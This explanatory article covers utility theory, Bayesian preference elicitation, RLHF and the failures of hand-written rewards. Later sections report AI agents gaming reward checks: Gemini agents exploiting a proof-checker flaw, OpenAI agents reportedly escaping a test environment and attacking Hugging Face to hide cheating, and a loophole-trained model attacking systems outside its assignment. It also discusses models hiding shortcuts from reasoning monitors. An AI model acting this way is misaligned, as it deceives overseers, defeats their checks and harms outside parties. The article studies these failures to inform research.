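# Learning Rewards from People or Writing Them Down: Bayesian Preference Elicitation and RLHF

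## What are utilities and rewards, and how can a person supply them?

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to learn enough about what they want to make a good decision for them. From about 2000, researchers in decision theory and AI made it Bayesian by treating what a person wants as an unknown quantity and using each answer to update the probabilities of its possible values. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became famous with OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2022, also learns from people's answers, though its developers kept only part of the older scheme. A designer can bypass both by writing the goal down as a formula or a program. The questions are how much a machine can learn about what people want from their answers and choices, when it is better to write the goal down, and whether any of these methods can settle which values the machine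 ought to serve.

In decision theory, a utility is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a score that a system learns to maximise. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that RLHF is based on the premise that the two ideas have converged, although they developed in separate fields with separate assumptions.

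### From a ranking to a utility function

In a University of Toronto lecture, *2534 Lecture 2*, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier uses a drinks order to show why giving a machine a goal isn't enough. Suppose someone prefers coffee to orange juice and orange juice to tea. The goal "coffee" doesn't tell a robot what to do if the coffee has run out or will take thirty minutes. A ranking would let the robot fall back on juice, but it isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. If there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody has made coffee, and the robot has enough charge to check only one place, the right choice depends on how much better coffee is than juice, which a ranking doesn't specify.

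Attaching numbers to the ranking does not by itself help a person choose between gambles, because any numbers in the right order will do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), one gamble offers even chances of prizes scored 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of prizes scored 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. Raising the top score from 5 to 10 keeps all four prizes in the same order, but the second gamble then has the higher average, 5.

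John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this in 1944, building on a 1926 idea of Frank Ramsey's. They set four conditions on preferences among lotteries, which are gambles with stated probabilities.

- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Someone whose preferences ran in a circle would pay to trade their way round it and finish with what they started with, minus the money.
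- **Continuity.** Given a bad, a middling and a good outcome, some mixture of the bad and the good is exactly as attractive to the person as the middling one. Many people protest that no chance of death is worth ten dollars. The usual reply is that they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same third prize, at the same probability, into two lotteries does not change which of them the person prefers.

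Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function *u*, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is each prize's utility multiplied by its probability, all added up:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

The theorem covers anyone whose choices are consistent in the required way, even if they never calculate this sum. The utility function is a summary of those choices.

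### The standard gamble

The theorem also suggests how to measure a utility. We give the best outcome being considered utility 1 and the worst utility 0. For any outcome in between, we offer the person a choice between having it for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. We vary *p* until the person no longer cares which they get. The two options then have equal utility, and the lottery's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the outcome's utility is *p*. Decision analysts call this question a standard gamble.

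The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about holidays. You like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam has utility 0, Bangkok has utility 3/4. If a lottery with only a small chance of Cardiff had been as good as Bangkok, Bangkok's utility would have been close to Amsterdam's.

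The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok must get 4, which is three quarters of the way between them. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, and the new numbers describe the same preferences. In general, we can multiply a utility function by any positive constant and add any other constant without changing any choices, much like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The zero point and the unit are conventions, so only ratios of differences are meaningful.

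This is a problem for anyone who wants to serve more than one person. Two travellers could give identical answers to every standard gamble even if the holidays range from terrible to wonderful for one and from bad to fairly bad for the other. We can't tell from their answers alone who would gain more from the ticket to Cardiff.

Real people also break the conditions. The best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. People first choose between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice implies that 0.11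 × u($1m) is greater than 0.10 × u($5m), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both. Decision theorists disagree about whether these people are making a mistake or independence is too strict a condition. Either way, a utility function recovered from somebody's answers describes an idealised version of that person.

Standard gambles are also difficult to use. Boutilier (2014), in *2534 Lecture 3*, noted that they demand unreasonable precision, that there are many outcomes to ask about, and that people struggle to judge whole outcomes at once. One remedy is to fix *p*, say at 0.85, and ask only whether the person prefers the outcome to the lottery. A yes gives a lower bound on the outcome's utility, and a no gives an upper bound. It is easier still to ask whether they prefer one outcome to another, without a lottery.

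Another remedy is to use structure in the utility function. If a buyer's feelings about each feature of a car do not depend on the other features, the utility of the whole car is a weighted sum of the features' scores. In one of Boutilier's examples, colour has weight 0.2, doors 0.3 and power 0.5. A red two-door car has the best colour and the best doors, which score 1 each, and its 280-horsepower engine scores 0.7, so its utility is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.85. A handful of local questions then covers thousands of cars. Boutilier also made the more general point that one can often find the best decision without knowing the whole utility function.

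### Rewards and long-run value

A utility function over outcomes suits a decision that somebody makes once. Machines more often face a series of decisions in which each one changes the situation for the next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto define reinforcement learning as learning by trial and error which policy collects the most reward over the long run.

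Their third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, uses the example of an office robot that collects empty soda cans. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies, somebody has to rescue and recharge the robot, and it gets a reward of −3.

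In this illustration, a successful search finds two cans on average. Searching with a high battery leaves it low one time in ten. Searching with a low battery ends in a rescue three times in ten, so its expected immediate reward is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. Recharging earns nothing, so on immediate reward alone, the robot should search when its battery is low.

The comparison changes once the future counts. The value of a state is the total reward that the robot can expect from there onwards under a given policy. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay; Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a separate handbook article, describes this as the mathematically simplest way to handle an interaction that may go on without limit. Take γ = 0.9 and a cautious policy that searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one:

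V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(high) + 0.1 V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high)

The solution gives values of about 18.3 for the high state and 16.5 for the low state. If the robot searches once on a low battery and then returns to the cautious policy, its expected return is 0.5 + 0.9 × [0.7 V(low) + 0.3 V(high)], or about 15.9. This is less than 16.5, so recharging is better even though it gives no immediate reward.

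A person supplies the rewards, and the learning algorithm works out the values. Any error in the rewards passes directly to the policy, even though supplying them seems like the easy part. "Value" in this technical sense has nothing to do with moral values, and Lambert and colleagues complain, fairly, that the double meaning muddles the RLHF literature.

Total reward resembles a utility for the robot's whole history, except that it must build up step by step. Using it also means assuming that the same action in the same state always earns the same reward on average. But human preferences drift, and Lambert and colleagues point out that even the way a screen displays the options can influence them.

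### Three ways to supply a reward

The first way is direct reward specification, in which a designer writes the reward down. Examples are the can-collecting robot's reward and a chess reward of plus one for winning and minus one for losing. The designer doesn't need data from anyone but has to know what reward to write.

The second way is to answer questions about it. This is preference elicitation proper. It uses standard gambles or easier, related questions, and the person whose preferences count has to do the work of answering them.

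In the third way, the system infers the reward from comparisons or behaviour. Someone might compare two clips of a robot moving, or do the task while the machine watches. Recovering a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists four difficulties with it: demonstrations do not robustly pin down a single reward function, somebody has to be able to give good demonstrations, the learner struggles to outperform its teacher, and people often do not act as they would want a machine to act. Comparisons are easier for people, who can often recognise a good performance that they could not give. The second and third ways overlap, since "do you prefer this or that?" is both a question about utility and a comparison. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025) distinguishes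 only between learning a goal from human feedback and defining it by hand in advance.

### From answers to probabilities

People are not perfectly consistent, so a system that learns from their choices needs a response model, an assumption about how likely each answer is given what the person really wants. The most common one for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. If options A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

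P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

In the Bradley-Terry formula, two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A gap of 1 gives a 0.73 chance of choosing the better option, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, as Lambert (2026) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, as with utilities. But doubling every reward makes the predicted choices more consistent, whereas doubling every utility leaves a person's choices unchanged. A standard gamble measures strength of preference by the risks a person would take, while the Bradley-Terry model estimates it from how consistently they choose.

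Bayes' rule turns a response model into a way of learning. Start with a probability for each hypothesis about the reward (the prior), multiply it by the probability of the observed answer under that hypothesis, and rescale so that the results add up to 1 (the posterior). Suppose there are just two hypotheses, that A beats B by 1 and that A loses to B by 1, and that they start out equally likely. The person picks A. That had a 0.73 chance under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so the posterior for the first is

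(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

If the person picks A three times out of three, the two likelihoods are 0.73³ ≈ 0.39 and 0.27³ ≈ 0.02, and the posterior rises to 0.95. If one of the three answers had been B, it would have cancelled one of the answers for A and left the posterior at 0.73. The calculation treats the answers as independent, which is doubtful if the same person has just repeated themselves. The result still leaves a 5 per cent chance that A is the worse option, and a careful system would use that figure to decide whether to ask again.

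RLHF applies the same response model to language. People compare pairs of replies from a language model, and developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to give the preferred reply the higher score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to write replies that score well, while a penalty keeps it close to the original model.

In Lambert's account, the MDP's state is the prompt and its action is the whole reply. The reply does not determine the next prompt, so an episode usually ends after one step, which makes long-run value equal to immediate reward. Developers also still use written rewards. They now train language models on verifiable rewards, which a program computes by, for example, checking the answer to a mathematics problem. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems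 and learned reward models for general requests.

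## When does writing the reward by hand work, and why does it fail?

Training on a hand-written reward usually works when the reward is an answer key for a mathematics test, but hand-written formulas for good driving have a poor record. Most of the difference comes from how easily a designer can define success in terms a computer can measure.

### The case for writing it down

Reinforcement learning assumes that rewards can express goals. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) quotes the textbook wording of Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which equates goals and purposes with "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of reward". If the hypothesis is right, a suitable reward exists for any goal, but someone still has to find it.

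Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that some measures of performance do not translate into a reward for each step. For example, a cleaning robot might need to visit every room exactly once. Whether it should be rewarded for entering the kitchen depends on whether it has already been there, so the designer has to add a record of past visits to the state before any step-by-step reward will work.

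A designer who can find the right reward has good reasons to write it down. Anyone can read a written reward before training begins and work out what a given behaviour would earn. It gives the same output the same score every time, which we can't expect of human judges. Each extra judgement costs almost nothing, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the large sets of human preferences that RLHF typically needs as often prohibitively costly. A written reward is also accurate where success is easy to check. For example, a program that compares a final answer with the key will make fewer mistakes than a person judging which of two solutions looks better.

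These advantages brought written rewards back into language-model training. Lambert divides the training that follows a model's initial training on text into three parts. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions and good replies. They then use RLHF and related methods, mostly for style and preferences that are hard to quantify. The newest part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In Lambert's account, Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced verifiable rewards to general-purpose assistants, and DeepSeek R1 scaled them up for reasoning.

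By October 2026 the leading companies were running tens of thousands of reward exercises at once, according to a Fortune report that the Romanian outlet Financiarul summarised in *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026). At that scale they relied on other AI models to set them up and monitor them. This weakens the argument that people can inspect hand-written rewards, because nobody reads all of them even though anyone could read each one.

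A verifiable reward also depends on its checker. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 problems from Formal Conjectures, a collection of problems for computer-checked proof. The researchers told the agents not to cheat. In the first hour the agents solved 37 problems. Then one found a flaw in the proof checker, and word of it spread through a shared library. Over the next 27 minutes, agents began exploiting the flaw to get false proofs of the remaining problems accepted. Nine per cent of the agents exploited it deliberately, 5 per cent resisted at first but then gave in, 24 per cent refused, and 62 per cent never noticed it. Some of those that refused reported other agents. The agents were not being trained during the experiment, but a training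 run that used the same checker would have rewarded the false proofs.

### What a written reward leaves out

Driving has no set of correct answers to score a driver against. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list eight things a good reward might have to include: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside it. Official statistics such as miles per collision cover only two of them.

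Anything a reward formula omits gets a weight of zero. If a driving formula rewards progress but leaves out passenger comfort, it doesn't penalize violent acceleration. The designer may care a great deal about comfort, but the algorithm learns only from the formula.

An omission in the scoring of a test may have contributed to a serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents reportedly broke out of the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to hide that they had cheated. According to Financiarul, Brad Knox and two co-authors examined the scoring. An agent that couldn't answer a question got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or the testers caught it cheating.

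Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and cheating escapes notice with probability *q*. Owning up scores 0 and cheating scores *q* on average, so cheating is better whenever it has any chance of going unnoticed. If the scoring also subtracted a penalty *c* for detected cheating, cheating's average score would be q − (1 − q)c. With a 10 per cent chance of escaping notice, any penalty above about 0.11 would make honesty the better choice. Knox thinks the scoring was probably one of the reasons for what the agents did, but this is a diagnosis after the event, and the agents' earlier training may have mattered more.

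A reward can also include the right things but weight them wrongly. Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, usually with help from the people who wrote them. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward a car would earn by driving well until it crashed halfway to its destination, and the total it would earn by staying parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the higher total to the drive that ended in a crash.

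For example, suppose a reward function gives a car one point for each percent of the trip it completes and subtracts 20 points for a collision. Crashing halfway earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, which is more than the 0 points for staying parked.

A larger penalty puts the two trips in the right order but may still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues used what amounts to a standard gamble. They looked for the probability *p* of a successful trip at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

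G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a trip. If we raise the penalty in our example to 150, a trip that ends in a crash totals −100 and *p* is one half, so the reward favours driving for any car that completes more than half its trips. To require fewer than one crash in 10,000 trips, we would need a penalty of about a million points.

Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old would. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, but the gap is so large that even a big error in the estimate wouldn't change the conclusion.

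Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty small, because a car that is still learning crashes often, and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives tolerably well, or raising the penalty to its proper level during training.

### When a proxy comes apart from the goal

Thirteen of the 19 driving papers used reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide the learner towards behaviour the designer expects to help. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and others penalised it for changing lanes. These behaviours are proxies, which usually accompany good driving but are not the goal. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. In one racing paper, the researchers admitted that their cars missed the best racing line partly because the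 reward kept them in the middle of the track.

Researchers often explain the failure of hand-written rewards with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This happens because a proxy tracks the goal over the range of behaviour the designer had in mind, but an optimiser searches outside that range. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a traffic system whose reward is the average speed of the cars. The cars could learn to keep the average high by blocking the on-ramps so that other traffic can't join the road.

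True goals can also conflict with each other, but Knox and colleagues distinguish those conflicts from ones where a true goal is sacrificed for something that isn't a goal in itself. If saving fuel and avoiding collisions both matter and have the right weights, an optimiser may burn more fuel to avoid a crash, and the overall result is better. Giving up safety to stay in the centre of the lane makes the overall result worse, because nobody wanted the centre of the lane for its own sake.

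Language models raise the same problem. Suppose a developer wants a model to take fewer shortcuts and penalises it whenever its written reasoning mentions one. The reasoning is a proxy for the behaviour, and the model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

Google has a policy meant to prevent this. The company's safety report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says Google avoids training directly against the monitors that check the model's reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for spotting misbehaviour.

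### Rewards for going in circles

In the best-known failure of a hand-written reward, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points along the course, and the agent learned to circle through the same places collecting them instead of finishing the race. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute many such cases to designers who misjudge how small rewards add up.

Language models make the same mistake when they write rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a case from DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The language model's reward included 0.02 for every step forward. If finishing the task earns 1, then 50 steps in any direction earn as much. The agent walked in circles, earned a high reward and completed the task about 5 per cent of the time. To fix this, the researchers checked for high reward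 combined with low success and warned the language model about it before its next attempt.

There is also a way to give hints without creating loops. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that one form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, which says roughly how promising it is. A move from *s* to *s′* then earns an extra

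F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Set γ to 1 for simplicity and take three squares with potentials 0, 1 and 2. An agent that moves from the first to the second and then the third earns 1 each time, but returning to the first costs it 2, so a full circuit earns nothing. With γ below 1, the extras over an endless run add up to −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does. They can speed up learning, but they can't make one policy overtake another.

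The reward adds 0.02 for each forward step but has no matching penalty for stepping back. Knox and colleagues studied ten driving papers closely and found that eight clearly used shaping, none of which discussed a guarantee of this kind.

### Trial and error

In practice, designers write a reward, train an agent, see what goes wrong and change the reward. All eight groups of driving researchers who described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way, as did 92 per cent of the 24 experts in a survey by Booth and colleagues. The method catches obvious failures such as the circling boat, and Booth and colleagues investigated what it misses.

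The experiment used a world small enough to check every answer. An agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it is hungry unless it has just eaten. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The designer chooses a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, in that order, reproduce the score exactly.

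Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, had an hour to produce the best agent they could. Sixteen submitted rewards that failed to encode the task, because in at least one arrangement of the food and water, the policy that earned the most reward did not get the best score. Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked when the food and water were close together, but only 14 worked when they were far apart. Nearly everyone added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the score alone.

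Writing the reward by hand failed mainly because participants misunderstood what rewards do. Most gave each state a number for how good it was, and only 30 per cent remarked that rewards accumulate. One chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink for ever. The agent gets 0.3 a step there, while walking to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way, at −1 a step. The participant made this error with only four numbers to read, which suggests that being able to read a reward is much less useful than knowing which policy it favours.

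Booth and colleagues also found that designers fit their rewards to the learning algorithm. They trained agents on 5,196 versions of the four numbers and ranked the versions by the agents' scores. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). In a separate comparison, one reward led to a total score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy arrangements, 15 had tried another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. For two of the four algorithms, the best of 107 rewards participants wrote was the plain 0, 0, 1, 1.

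The study used one toy problem and a one-hour session, and professionals with more time might do better. They would also face harder problems, often with no agreed score to check their rewards against. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted instead of a full statement of it.

Writing the reward is still difficult when a language model does it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, had Gemini 3 write rewards for setting pandemic lockdowns, giving insulin and driving on a highway. They ranked 500 sample runs by each reward and compared the result with the ranking under the true reward. Giving the model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often produced no better match than giving it no description.

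### What cheating rates can reveal

Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) notes that people have publicised many cases of reasoning models exploiting their specifications since late 2024. The newest figures look better. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports tests by the security startup Gray Swan, which gave AI agents 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent. Models from several other companies had rates in double figures. Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents have such opportunities many times a day. If each opportunity is independent, an agent with a rate of 0.8 per cent has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

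Gray Swan says that models often learn to cheat in training, when a developer rewards them for passing a check and they find a way to pass it without doing the task. That is plausible, but its cheating rates are for finished models, so they don't measure how good any particular reward was. A developer might have written checks that models couldn't cheat, or trained the habit away afterwards. An Alignment Forum post, *why do models task game* (2026), reports that models that cheat more as agents also make up more answers to impossible questions. This may reflect a general tendency to bluff or differences in what developers care about.

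An experiment that changes the reward is better evidence. In one that Financiarul also describes, Anthropic researchers trained a model on tasks with known loopholes and repeatedly rewarded it for using them. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

### Do learned rewards avoid these failures?

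A common response is to learn the reward from comparisons instead of asking designers for numbers, which Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier had argued are hard for people to supply. This helps when designers leave something out of the reward. For example, a passenger who compares two rides can object to the jerky one even if no engineer thought to include comfort.

But the comparisons have to contain the difference. Suppose that the true reward for a ride is *a* times its progress plus *b* times its smoothness. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of each answer depends only on

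r(A) − r(B) = a × (difference in progress) + b × (difference in smoothness)

If the two rides in every comparison are equally smooth, the last term is always zero, so every value of *b* fits the data equally well. Anyone reading a written reward that leaves out comfort can see that it gives comfort no weight. A neural network trained on these comparisons may give comfort any weight, and a reader can't tell which by inspecting the network.

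Learned rewards are also proxies. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimisation, in which training pushes a policy towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly. A common symptom is a bias towards longer answers. People would rate the circling boat poorly if they watched the whole race, but someone has to show it to them. Learning a reward therefore replaces errors in writing it with errors in estimating it. This can help when people recognise success more easily than they can define it, but not in arithmetic, where the answer key is already correct.

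Designers can also combine written and learned rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues begin with a written reward and learn a correction to it. They train a policy on the current reward, ask for comparisons between its behaviour and that of an older reference policy, adjust the correction and repeat. Their method discourages changes where the written reward agrees with the answers. Where it disagrees, the method tends to lower the score of the behaviour that lost the comparison instead of raising the winner's. On a set of tasks where policies can game the written reward, this method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons. However, a program generated the answers from the same Bradley-Terry model that the method assumes, and real people's answers may not fit that model as well.

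In the work on lockdowns, insulin and driving, language models propose the features of the reward, such as the share of the population in critical condition and the severity of the restrictions, and comparisons between imagined outcomes set the weights. The comparisons can't give weight to a feature that nobody has proposed. The resulting rewards matched the true ones better than those that a language model wrote directly, though again the answers came from a formula or another language model.

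## How did Bayesian researchers infer a person's utilities from a few questions?

Before 2000, decision analysts who advised patients usually either interviewed each one at length or used a single utility function for everybody.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa described the standard interview in 1976. It works best when a person's utility is a sum of parts, such as weighted scores for a car's colour, doors and power. The analyst asks about each part separately, then asks more questions to find the weights. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) call this procedure a gold standard in many applications, but add that simple sums rarely fit the utilities that medical researchers have recorded. Analysts therefore usually went back to asking about every outcome.

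In their main example, a pregnant woman is deciding whether to have a test for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. Each outcome combines five facts: which test she had, whether the fetus has the condition, whether the pregnancy ended in miscarriage or termination, what she knew about the fetus, and whether she later had a successful pregnancy. These have 3, 2, 3, 3 and 2 possible values, which makes 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour, so a full interview would take more than six hours. Practitioners also told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers became much more common after the first few questions.

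Interviews were slow partly because each outcome needed a series of standard gambles. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a typical medical version. The interviewer describes a health condition and a new drug that cures it with probability *p* and otherwise causes a painless death, then asks whether the patient would take the drug. The interviewer varies *p* to find the point where the patient is indifferent between taking the drug and refusing it. The result depends partly on the order in which the interviewer tries different values of *p*, and people make the most mistakes near the point of indifference.

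The alternative was a "universal" utility function for all patients, which led, for example, to the recommendation that every pregnant woman over 35 have prenatal testing. The chance of Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, but the tests carry a risk of miscarriage. Suppose, for simplicity, that testing causes a miscarriage in 1 pregnancy in 200. If a woman would mind an undetected case of Down's syndrome as much as a miscarriage, the test is worthwhile once the chance of Down's is above 1 in 200. If she would mind a miscarriage twice as much, the test is worthwhile only above 1 in 100, which she reaches at a later age. A single cut-off age therefore suits only women who weigh the two outcomes in one particular ratio. Chajewska and colleagues analysed a fuller model of the decision and also found that the best choice depended heavily on the woman's attitudes to these outcomes.

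### Asking only what the decision needs

Chajewska, Koller and Parr treated each patient's utilities as unknown quantities with a probability distribution, instead of trying to find the whole utility function. Many medical centres had already recorded people's utilities to assess the costs and benefits of new treatments, and these records could supply the prior for a new patient. Their program then repeats four steps.

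1. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility under the current probabilities. In prenatal testing, a strategy specifies which test to have, if any, and whether to end the pregnancy after each possible result.
2. Estimate how much the patient would lose on average by accepting that strategy now. If the expected loss is below a threshold chosen in advance, stop and recommend it.
3. Otherwise, ask the question whose answer is expected to improve the decision most.
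4. Update the probabilities with the answer and return to the first step.

Each question is a standard gamble with a fixed *p*, and the patient answers yes or no. The program may ask about a different outcome in the next question, before it has found the indifference point for the current one.

### Why the mean utility is enough to choose a strategy

In the first step, the program can choose a strategy using only the average utility of each outcome, even though infinitely many utility functions could be the right one.

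If we know the utility function *u*, and strategy *d* leads to outcome *s* with probability Pr(s | d), the strategy's expected utility is the usual sum:

EU(d, u) = Σₛ Pr(s | d) u(s)

If we don't know *u* but have a probability P(u) for each candidate, we average this over the candidates:

EU(d, P) = Σᵤ P(u) Σₛ Pr(s | d) u(s)

The chance of each outcome is the same whichever candidate is correct, so we can change the order of the sums:

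EU(d, P) = Σₛ Pr(s | d) ū(s), where ū(s) = Σᵤ P(u) u(s)

Here ū(s) is the mean utility of outcome *s*. For example, suppose a strategy has a 10 per cent chance of leading to an outcome whose utility is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. That outcome adds either 0.02 or 0.08 to the strategy's expected utility, an average of 0.05. Multiplying the mean utility, 0.5, by 10 per cent also gives 0.05. The same argument holds for a continuous distribution, with integrals in place of the sums over candidates.

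The program can therefore solve an ordinary decision problem using the mean utilities. It works backwards through a tree of possible events, taking an average where the outcome depends on chance and choosing the best option where the patient decides.

Whether to ask another question depends on how uncertain the utilities are, as well as on their means. An outcome whose utility is known to be 0.5 can have the same mean as one whose utility could be anything from 0 to 1, and they would then lead to the same recommendation. Only a question about the second outcome might change that recommendation.

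### What a question is worth

The value of information is how much the answer to a question is expected to improve the final decision. To calculate it, we find the best strategy after each possible answer, average the expected utilities of those strategies weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtract the expected utility of the best strategy without the answer.

Suppose a patient has to choose between two treatments. The first has a known utility of 0.6. The second's utility for this patient is unknown, and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its expected utility is 0.5, so without asking the patient any questions, we would recommend the first treatment.

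Now we ask whether the outcome's utility is above 0.6. There is a 0.4 chance of a yes, which would put the utility between 0.6 and 1, with a mean of 0.8, and we would switch to the second treatment. After a no, we would stay with the first. The expected utility with the question is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68

This is 0.08 more than the 0.6 we could get without asking. The same calculation for other thresholds gives the following values.

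| Question about the second treatment | Chance of yes | Mean utility after yes | Expected utility of the decision | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it above 0.2? | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Is it above 0.5? | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| Is it above 0.6? | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.680 | 0.080 |
| Is it above 0.9? | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.635 | 0.035 |

Asking about 0.2 would not help the decision because neither answer would make the second treatment better than the first. A yes would only make the two equal. We would learn the most about the utility itself by asking about 0.5, which would cut the range of possible utilities exactly in half, but asking about 0.6 is slightly more useful for the decision.

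After the question about 0.6, further questions could not improve the choice of treatment. We choose the second treatment if the utility is above 0.6 and the first otherwise, and we would do the same if we knew the exact utility. Finding that number would take a whole series of gambles.

### Why the best question is at a tie

The best threshold in the example is the utility at which the two treatments are equally good. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable question about an outcome always has its threshold at a point where two strategies are equally good.

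The researchers first assumed that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. If we plot a strategy's expected utility against the unknown utility of one outcome, we get a straight line. In the example, the line for the first treatment is flat at 0.6 and the line for the second rises from 0 to 1, so they cross at 0.6.

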